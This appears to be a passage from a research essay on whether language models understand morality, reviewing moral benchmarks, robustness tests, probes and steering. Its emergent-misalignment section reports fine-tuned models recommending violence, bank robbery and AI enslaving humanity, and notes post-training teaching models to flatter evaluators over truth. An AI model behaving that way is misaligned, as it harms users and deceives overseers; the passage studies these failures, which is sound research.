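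Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral tests with arithmetic tests. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as those caused by believing that division always makes a number smaller. It would compress a pile of school exam papers very well. It might also have to work out the right answers to predict which pupils would find them, but nobody could tell that from its answers alone. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise moral evaluations for mostly checking whether models match human judgements on tidy cases. More informative tests change the cases and look at what happens to the answers.

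### Unfamiliar cases

Models train on text that includes the standard tests of moral judgement and much commentary on them, so a model can do well on those tests from memory. Haas and colleagues want new questions designed to mislead a model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

Men sometimes donate sperm to an infertile son and his wife, which makes the child the son's half-sibling. A description of this resembles text about incest, and a model that relied on the resemblance might condemn the donation as incest. Someone who understands what is wrong with incest would notice that no relatives had sex, and would think instead about whether everyone had agreed freely and what to tell the child.

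In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, where models' ratings had closely matched people's. After the rewording, the match was significantly worse. The size of the drop varied between models, which suggests that some depend on familiar wording more than others.

### Features that nobody has pointed out

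Kilov and colleagues noticed that most test cases already highlight many of the morally important features for the model. In one published case, a tech company sends a reviewer named Emma a product that she finds "potentially harmful to users". She must choose between criticising it publicly and keeping quiet to protect her relationship with the company. The case leaves out irrelevant details such as the colour of the box, states the harm outright, and gives two options. Other cases use verbs such as "steal" and "lie". A model could find the important features of such cases just by looking for moral words.

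Their first experiment used 12 published cases of this sort. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Ordinary people answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best of the four to six human answers to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four models did significantly better than the human answers at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with an advantage equivalent to winning about 58% of such comparisons. No model did significantly worse than the human answers at any of these tasks.

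The second experiment used 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and no morally loaded language. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the features that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its answers would win only about 41% of comparisons with human answers. It and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. But no model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models apparently reasoned about as well as people from the features they identified, even though some models missed more of what mattered.

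We would expect this decline from models that rely partly on moral vocabulary, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The new cases were less familiar and less tidy than the old ones, and either difference could have caused the decline. The comparison also favoured people, because it used the best human answers but each model's first answer.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the raters did not prefer their answers to those of ordinary people. Perhaps ordinary people are just as good at seeing what matters, or perhaps the raters could not recognise a better moral analysis. If they could not, their ratings are also weak evidence about the models.

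### Changes that should not matter

A model that grasps why lying is wrong should judge a lie to one's husband the same way whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that relies on surface statistics may be swayed by any detail that accompanies harsher or milder verdicts in its training text. Haas and colleagues recommend running each case many times with different wordings and formats. They cite research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.

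Mood can have a similar effect. Shaw and colleagues (2026) added short emotional stories, unrelated to the case being judged, to models' prompts. According to Zhu and Lazar, this shifted the models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reused these stories in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short moral cases and kept 1,000. They made noisy versions by adding a happy, sad or neutral story, irrelevant details, or an unrelated earlier conversation. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each version.

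To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each feature into a long string of numbers and scores how close two features are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. They matched every feature in one list with its nearest counterpart in the other and averaged the scores. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61, while lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A very small model, with half a billion weights, scored close to the unrelated-case level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

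But because the score is an average, it can hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a list has ten features that each score 0.85, and a sad story makes the model leave out the fact that the patient never gave consent. If the nearest remaining feature scores 0.6, the average falls only to 0.825. Most of the models did list a different number of features when the noise was added. The researchers think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to rule out a real moral change.

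Both results can be right, because Shaw and colleagues studied judgements, while the later study examined lists of considerations. A model might list the same considerations after a sad story but weigh them differently, as people do when they are upset. The later study also used newer models than the 2025 experiments and let them reason at length before answering.

#### The same dilemma in other words

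Libert and colleagues tested decisions directly by giving nine models three simulated jobs, each of which led to a dilemma with two defensible options. In one, a customer-support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly woman who had already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. They worded each dilemma in five ways without changing the facts, and ran each version 100 times.

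For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one dilemma changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, from almost never to almost always. No people took this test, so it is hard to know how much instability is acceptable. People's moral judgements also shift with the wording and order of cases, but an employer would worry about an employee who reversed her decision 99 times out of 100 because a memo was rephrased.

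The argument from compression is complicated by the fact that a change of wording can be irrelevant to the morality of a case but relevant to predicting what someone will write about it. A narrator who says that a man "fudged" some figures will probably judge him more gently than one who says he "falsified" them, even if the man did the same thing. A base model that predicts well should therefore change its forecast with the verb. This change would show only that the model has picked up information about the narrator, and the model may still understand the man's conduct well. This explanation is less adequate for an assistant, since people who ask it for advice want a verdict on the case, not a guess about the narrator.

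### Changes that should matter

A model could pass every test of stability by giving the same answer to everything. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study, where a model that listed "honesty, harm and fairness" for every case would get a perfect score. Tests of competence also have to include changes that should alter the answer. For example, most people think it is fine for a man to lie to his wife to keep her surprise party secret. A model that judges by the words "lied to his wife" will miss the difference the party makes, which a model that grasps what is wrong with lying will usually recognise.

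Libert and colleagues raised the stakes of each dilemma in five steps. For instance, the price of the elderly woman's new plan rose from a trivial fee to half of her monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% of the time at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of nine models and three dilemmas, the model's choices moved fairly steadily in one direction or stayed flat. But GPT-5.4 recommended the elderly woman's plan less and less often up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth.

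So the same models whose answers shifted with the wording mostly responded sensibly to what was at stake. This is some evidence of moral grasp, but a model that only reacted to alarming phrases such as "half her pension" could produce much the same curve. A flat line also counts as orderly. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended the plan about equally often at every price, which shows no sensitivity to the woman's situation.

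In a final variation, the researchers added facts that settled the dilemma. In one dilemma, a customer of a financial firm wanted to know how it handled her data, and the agent could either answer from internal documents or send her a link to the official policy. In one version, the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors, and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had always favoured openness in this dilemma, and it still chose to give her the details from the internal documents. A person who valued openness because it keeps customers well informed would not have done so after learning that the details might be wrong.

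These tests measure what a model does when given a job, which only indirectly shows what it understands. A person can understand exactly what is at stake and still waver. Consistent choices are therefore stronger evidence that a model understands than inconsistent choices are that it doesn't.

### Whether choices form a ranking

If wounding a bystander is worse than burning down a temple, and burning down a temple is worse than betraying an ally, then wounding a bystander should be worse than betraying an ally. Choices that follow this pattern are called transitive. Someone whose choices form a cycle cannot be ranking the options by how wrong they are.

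Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, hurt feelings, unfairness and disloyalty. For each of the 21 possible pairs, the model had to choose the morally worse situation by answering "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each number, as one would to calculate a code length, rather than having it generate an answer. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all.

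The more probable choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model gave every one of those choices a probability of at least 90% in only 8 of the 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 of those also meeting the 90% threshold.

Wasson and colleagues interpret this as partial and unstable structure. The choices still show far more structure than chance would produce. Of the 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) ways to settle 21 pairs, only 5,040 fit a ranking, so coin flips would produce one about once in 400 sets. However, a habit of choosing whichever situation comes first can also produce a ranking if the seven kinds of wrong always appear in the same sequence, and that ranking will reverse when the order is reversed. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order almost completely reversed the ranking. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the order of presentation changed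 the ranking or the way in which the choices failed to form one.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in an earlier experiment. Wasson and colleagues call this shared ranking an artefact, because for most of these models the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. But averaging may also cancel out the effect of presentation order and leave a real signal. Four models from different companies probably wouldn't agree with each other, and with people, by accident. They may only be agreeing about severity, though, since people had rated the physical harms in every set as more severe than the disloyal acts.

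Even a perfect compressor might fail the main version of this test. Suppose a third of writers rank harm worst, then betrayal, then unfairness. Another third rank betrayal worst, then unfairness, then harm, and the rest rank unfairness worst, then harm, then betrayal. Each writer is consistent, but two-thirds of them think harm is worse than betrayal, two-thirds think betrayal is worse than unfairness, and two-thirds think unfairness is worse than harm. A model that predicted these writers perfectly would reproduce all three majorities, so its preferences would be circular.

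Wasson and colleagues also ran a test suited to a predictor of a divided public, in which the probabilities only have to match some mixture of consistent rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This seems to count against the idea that models have learned the spread of people's moral rankings, but these models had all been through post-training, which does not reward them for matching how often writers say each thing. The researchers also had to switch off the models' ability to reason before answering. Earlier work found that people's own moral choices tend to be transitive, allowing for some variation from one choice to the next.

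### Whether reasons fit choices

Hills's account of moral understanding requires a person to draw conclusions from reasons, so a reason unconnected to the verdict suggests a lack of understanding. A model that has learned only the style of moral argument might attach moral-sounding language to any choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls this "moral ventriloquism".

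Researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including that of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife and wonders whether to steal it. Other language models then sorted the answers into the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stages people think about punishment and their own interests, at the middle ones about rules and what others expect, and at the highest about universal principles. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4 and roughly 20% at stages 5 and 6, whereas 86% of the models' answers fell into stages 5 and 6.

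Kasat and colleagues conclude that post-training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral thought. But writing about the Heinz dilemma comes largely from psychologists, philosophers and their students, who talk about rights and human dignity more than most adults do. A base model that predicted this writing well would sound just as lofty. The comparison with ordinary adults shows that models talk differently from them, but models may still understand what they say.

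The researchers also found that each model's answers stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, and they describe the answers as logically indistinguishable. That goes too far, because someone who appealed to the right to life in Heinz's case and to the duties that promises create in another would be at a high stage both times while saying quite different things.

Their more telling result is that some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers classed as low-stage, although for most models the two broadly agreed. But a choice probably doesn't have a stage. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their decisions, because someone might decide against stealing the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a law that protects everyone. A better test would change the fact that a model's reason depends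 on and check whether its choice changes too. If a model says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is at stake, it should change its answer when the drug only cures baldness.

### The philosophers' checklists

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) graded models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. Philosophers wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, with 10 to 30 weighted points that a good analysis should cover, and another language model checked each answer against its checklist. Zhu and Lazar report that leading models' answers typically covered only about 60 to 75% of the philosophers' points.

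Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays, so they had models write the checklists mentioned earlier. In a sample of 100 cases, the checklists from three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Considerations that only the models listed also outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one. Some of the low scores were due to the philosophers' points, 44% of which Zhu and Lazar judged to break the benchmark's own rule about being general enough. Rewriting those points raised models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average.

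Presentation seems to matter in other tests as well. RIET Lab built a small benchmark for applying moral principles and tested twelve leading models on it. The lab concluded that the required output format and its own framing of the task caused a large part of the poor results.

Zhu and Lazar's most puzzling result comes from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion weights and would fit on a phone. Its checklists captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points, less than 8 percentage points behind the best model, but its ordinary answers scored only 54.4%. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge and can apply it to a case. This might be true, since a small model could learn most moral considerations early if they are common in text and useful for predicting it.

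The other possibility is that the test is easy. One of the philosophers' points is for an answer that "explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected", which would suit almost any dilemma. A model that always listed the people affected, their consent, honesty and the long-term consequences could earn many points even if it used few details of the case. One could check this by scoring a checklist written for Emma's product review against the philosophers' points for another dilemma. If it covered 60% of them, 81% would be much less impressive. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's list another philosopher would cover.

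The small model's score is awkward for the argument from compression in either case. Leading models predict text much better than a model of this size, so if the checklist test measured the kind of understanding that comes with better prediction, one would expect a larger gap. The models' scores differ more on ordinary answers, at about 68 to 72% for the three leading models and 54 to 58% for the four small ones. Writing a good answer takes judgement about what to include, as Zhu and Lazar point out, and moral reasoning is more than naming as many considerations as possible. But post-training also affects how long and thorough a model's answers are.

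These results do not support a confident verdict either way. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes leading models as probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. The first of the 2025 experiments is consistent with this for tidy cases, but the second suggests it was not yet true of several models in messy ones. Human baselines are also becoming less reliable. The 2026 sensitivity study avoided them partly because so many online survey takers now use AI to write their answers. One study it cites found signs of this in up to 45% of submissions.

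### Assistants and base models

The argument from compression is about what a model learns from predicting text, but these studies tested assistants. Kasat and colleagues' "Base-RLHF" category refers to models with ordinary post-training from human feedback, not base models.

Post-training could make a model look better than prediction alone would, so an assistant's good score may reflect more than compression. Post-training teaches the model to answer the question, and human raters tend to reward answers that mention rights, harm and fairness. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that it can also teach models to please their evaluators at the expense of the truth. Much of the ability to reason at length before answering, which the 2026 sensitivity study switched on and the ranking study switched off, also comes from post-training.

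It could also make a model look worse, and it may partly explain the narrow range of verdicts and values that Russo and colleagues found in assistants. If an assistant overlooks a consideration, its base model may still represent it.

Kasat and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of post-training by including a model tuned for programming, which they believe had less moral training than the others. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, as they expected, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than six of the other twelve models', including GPT-4o's. This gives little support to the idea that moral post-training makes models reason at a high stage, although the programming model was also trained as an assistant.

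Evidence from base models is scarcer. Simmons's result for OPT shows that a model can learn from prediction alone which moral words go with which speakers, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell what matters in a new case.

Base models do not follow instructions well, but Wasson and colleagues' method of reading probabilities directly would test them without any. If a model gives "lie" a probability of 1/2 in the earlier sentence about the man who knew the figures were false, the word takes 1 bit. It should still take about 1 bit if the sentence adds that the man's name is Peter or that it is raining. The sentence could then be changed to "She knew the figures were false, but he did not when he gave them to her, so what he told her was a". This version keeps the words "knew", "false" and "told her", but the man is no longer lying. A model that relied on those words would still need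 only about 1 bit for "lie". One that kept track of who knew what would give a higher probability to something like "mistake", and might need 6 bits or more to encode "lie".

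## Evidence from inside the models

Two models could give "lie" the same probability in every tested version of the sentence about the false figures, even if only one tracks what the man knew. A new sentence might show the difference, but looking inside the models could show it more directly, just as reading the two programs is enough to tell LOOK-UP from EQUATION.

A language model is much harder to interpret. Each layer turns every token of a text into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal activity. Nobody chose what the numbers stand for, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

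### Probes and steering

A probe takes a list of numbers describing a model's activity, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. To build one for lying, researchers would record the model's activity on sentences that describe lies and on similar sentences that don't, then adjust the weights until the probe sorted the sentences correctly. The finished weights also define a direction, which is the change in activity that would raise the total fastest.

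If the probe also works on new sentences, the activity contains information about lying or about something correlated with it, possibly vocabulary. If "swore" and "pretended" appear more often in the sentences about lies, a probe can succeed by detecting those words. The model may also not use the information the probe detects.

Beckmann and Queloz describe three checks on whether a pattern of activity in a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern should become active when the input is about the bridge. Nothing else should activate it as strongly, since otherwise it might represent famous landmarks in general. Changing the pattern should also change what the model writes.

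Researchers make this last check by steering. While the model is running, they add a multiple of a direction to its activity:

new activity = old activity + α × direction.

A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. Researchers can also remove the direction, which they call ablation. A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model's output, so a good experiment includes random directions for comparison and checks that the text still makes sense. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but the direction may not represent what the researchers think it does. For example, a direction that only made the word "lie" more likely would pass a crude test for a concept of lying.

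### Six moral concerns in base models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied probes to three base models from the OLMo family, so post-training cannot explain the results. The study used Moral Foundations Theory, in which people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. These include the five that Simmons counted in models' vocabulary (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and a later version of the theory adds liberty.

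Another language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each concern. One sentence in each pair involved the concern, and the other was morally neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each concern on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. All six probes were nearly perfect on the test pairs.

The probes were already nearly perfect at the first of the smaller model's 16 layers, where the model has hardly begun to combine words into larger meanings. A probe at that layer may be detecting little more than vocabulary. The test sets were also small, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

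Reblitz-Richardson therefore relied more on how the six directions were related. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If all six had been the same, the model would only have been detecting that a text was about morality, and if all had been at right angles, nothing would have linked the six concerns. The average cosine in the smaller model was about 0.26, so the directions were distinct but had something in common.

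Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way, on sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic, to check whether any set of probes that compares striking sentences with bland ones would give a similar result. These worked just as well, but their average cosine was only 0.013. The shared component therefore seems related to morality, but it could still be emotion, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting. The study did not include a set of probes for different kinds of emotional but non-moral content, which would help settle this.

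The study also tracked the smaller model early in its training. At the start, the probes did no better than chance and the average cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy had reached 97% and the cosine 0.34. Over the next 31,000 steps, accuracy hardly changed and the cosine fell slowly to 0.29, as the directions moved apart. A model trained on prediction apparently learns to recognise moral subject matter early on. This fits the result that very small models can list most of the considerations on philosophers' checklists.

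#### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on 300 short dilemmas that each set two concerns against each other. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. If a model represents this as a conflict between those two concerns, the direction for such dilemmas should be partly a mixture of the directions for care and authority.

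The two relevant concerns accounted for a modest share of a dilemma's direction, about 12% on average, compared with about 4% for pairs of concerns that the dilemma did not involve. The two relevant concerns contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the concerns rather than a judgement that has already resolved it.

The evidence supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The probes were trained to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would not be expected to detect a verdict even if the model had formed one. Testing for a verdict would require a probe trained on dilemmas that people resolve in different ways. Much of the remaining 88% may also reflect style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the earlier sentences were plain statements. But representing both concerns at once is already part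 of what Anna, the journalist deciding whether to lie to her parents, does well.

#### The missing division

Moral Foundations Theory divides the six concerns into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions did not divide this way in any of the three models. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places on opposite sides of that division.

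This is weak evidence against the division. There are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so the predicted split had a one-in-ten chance of fitting best by luck. Even if it had fitted best, the result would not have met the one-in-twenty threshold that researchers usually require.

Reblitz-Richardson says that the structure reflects corpus statistics, meaning patterns in the training text, more than the theory. That alone doesn't count against understanding, because everything a base model learns comes from patterns in its training data, as did Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Whether the structure shows understanding depends on whether the patterns track values. Care and sanctity might be close because both involve protecting something vulnerable, as the study suggests, which would be a moral connection. They might also be close because sentences about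 both tend to mention bodies and disease, which could be a coincidence of vocabulary.

The result may not count against the theory either. The two groups partly reflect which values people tend to hold together. Those who care most about loyalty also tend to care about authority and sanctity, and are more often conservative. A model could represent this pattern without representing betrayal and desecration as similar acts.

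### Steering moral judgements

Yu and colleagues studied seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and post-trained versions of them. For each of the five original concerns, they took the model's average activity on about 200 short scenarios about that concern and subtracted its average activity on comparison scenarios to get a direction. Some of the comparison scenarios described breaches of convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. These are a better comparison than neutral text, because a direction that only detected unusual behavior would not separate them from the scenarios about the concern.

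They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. All five directions separated the relevant posts from comparison posts in all seven base models, but often not by much. In the weakest cases, a relevant post may have scored higher than a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These figures come from whichever layer worked best for each direction. The separation was weaker than on tidy pairs of sentences, where scores were near-perfect.

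Post-training changed this structure but did not create it. In Llama-3.1-8B it made care stand out more, while in Qwen2.5-7B it made all five concerns harder to separate. It also made some models more consistent. In about a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a moral concern typically scored lower than the comparison posts, when they should have scored higher. After post-training, this happened in only 4% of layers.

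Yu and colleagues also steered the models during a questionnaire about how much each concern matters. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a positive push along the concern's direction steadily raised the model's scores for that concern, and a negative push steadily lowered them. Half of the models were base models, which are trained only to predict text, so prediction alone can produce moral directions that affect a model's answers.

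A direction that merely favoured caring words might have a similar effect on questions about caring. But a preference for certain words less easily explains why pushing models towards the three concerns that hold groups together also made their stated politics more conservative, as moral psychologists would expect. The models linked these concerns in the way people do, which supports the idea that the missing division has more to do with people than with acts. But this is still knowledge of who values what, which is closer to the anthropologist's understanding of a village than to knowing why an act is wrong.

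For some models, Yu and colleagues broke the activity down further with sparse autoencoders, which express it as a combination of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a very large set. In one model, the features most closely aligned with care included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a concern usually worked at least as well as steering with its overall direction. A model that distinguishes kinds of suffering represents more than harm in general, but none of these tests checked whether it uses the distinction to judge cases differently.

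### Emergent misalignment

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, suggests that models may connect very different kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent advice and to write that AI should enslave humanity, although the examples mentioned neither subject.

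The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the retrained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions. Nature Asia reports that the effect also appeared in a Qwen model.

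The most interesting result about moral understanding came from a control experiment in which the training examples presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. The code was nearly the same, but the user had now asked for it, so supplying it was teaching rather than something closer to sabotage. The model's wider behaviour apparently depended on this moral difference, which is not in the code.

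However, Nadaf did not find the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training on the insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. At the first step of training, the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but this did not show up in its later behaviour.

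#### Villains in the training text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that was an assistant rather than a base model but had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of that training cannot fully explain it.

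Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after the bad training. One of the features that had become more active, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

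They suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character when it first learns to predict text. Further training on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because that makes the advice more probable. Those characters would also rob banks, so the model starts to recommend bank robbery too. In terms of compression, a shift towards one kind of character can shorten the code for thousands of bad answers at once. This explanation fits Andreas's toy encyclopedia, where the network learned to represent types of author.

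Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of one model's answers misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never did this. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they found many stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the training text evidently matters as well as its moral content.

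Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training. Nadaf showed the model the same answer twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Removing this shared part during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

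This is strong causal evidence that the structure matters in that model. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment did not separate the broad effect from the narrow one. The model had also already been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show that the structure came from prediction.

#### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of evil characters obscures a more ordinary process. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the bad training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern consistently.

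Format also made a large difference. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction that seemed to carry the misalignment also varied. In one model, the direction produced by insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one produced by bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4% to 15%.

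These results are evidence against a single mechanism that makes a model evil, but not necessarily against the model having moral knowledge. Li and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal activity was for different questions. Two questions may produce similar activity because they raise similar moral issues or because both ask for advice. Their experiments on format suggest that similarity in the form of the questions plays a large part.

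*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, differences in the length of the training answers explained most of the apparent speed with which a few good examples made a misaligned model behave well again. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick recovery in GPT-4o after 120 examples of secure code. Their result may have had a different cause, but it would be risky to conclude from such a recovery that the model had simply switched back to good values.

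#### One scale of good and bad?

If a model had a single representation of good and bad, further training might reverse it, so that the model pursued what it had previously avoided, as in the reversed explanation of Nora's choices. This would also be good evidence that the model understood human values, because a model can't reliably do the opposite of what people value without a good description of what they value.

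Actual misaligned models, by contrast, answer most questions normally, and their bad behaviour takes different forms. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that one feature led a model to boast about ruling the world, while another led it to lecture people on how men and women should behave.

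Some of the training data that produces the effect isn't immoral. In one experiment that Domingues and colleagues mention, the examples expressed unpopular tastes. Li and colleagues quote an answer from this dataset in which the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Liking bad music isn't wrong, so if a model treats it as similar to recommending crimes, the two must share something broader than moral badness, perhaps perversity or being unlike a normal assistant.

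*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found a related confusion, in which moral value influenced models' judgements of grammatical and economic value more than it influences people's, as if a kind sentence were also a more grammatical one. Removing the directions associated with morality corrected this. Some models thus seem to have a general representation of good and bad that combines kinds of value people keep apart, along with more specific representations that steering can separate.

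Emergent misalignment is better evidence that models represent kinds of speaker than that they represent a single scale of value. To represent a villain, a model has to encode which bad acts go together, for example that someone who would sabotage a stranger's program might also praise a dictator. But it could have learned this from fiction, in which villains do many bad things, without representing what makes those acts bad.

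### Testing the representation of a lie

A more decisive experiment would examine how a model represents the facts on which a verdict depends. For the sentence about the false figures, researchers could look for activity in a base model that represents whether the man believed the figures. They would need examples with the same words but different beliefs, such as the version in which only the woman knew the truth. They could then alter that activity without changing the sentence, as Nanda and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

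If the model understands what lying is, making it represent the man as sincere should lower the probability of "lie" and raise that of "mistake". It should also make the model predict that the woman is less likely to accuse him of deceiving her, and that he is more likely to be surprised when she shows him the real figures. The same change should have similar effects when the lie is about an affair or a used car, but little effect on a story about theft.

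If the model relies on surface statistics, the researchers might find no such activity when both sets of examples use the same vocabulary. They might also find activity that can be altered without changing the verdict, in which case the model has information about the man's beliefs but doesn't use it to judge him. Or altering the activity might change only the word "lie" in the story.

The result could also be mixed. A model might use the man's beliefs when he speaks to his wife but rely on stock phrases when he testifies in court, much as Othello-GPT seems to use separate rules for different parts of the board. Researchers would then have to find out how many situations each mechanism covers, and especially which one the model uses when a story is unlike anything in its training data.
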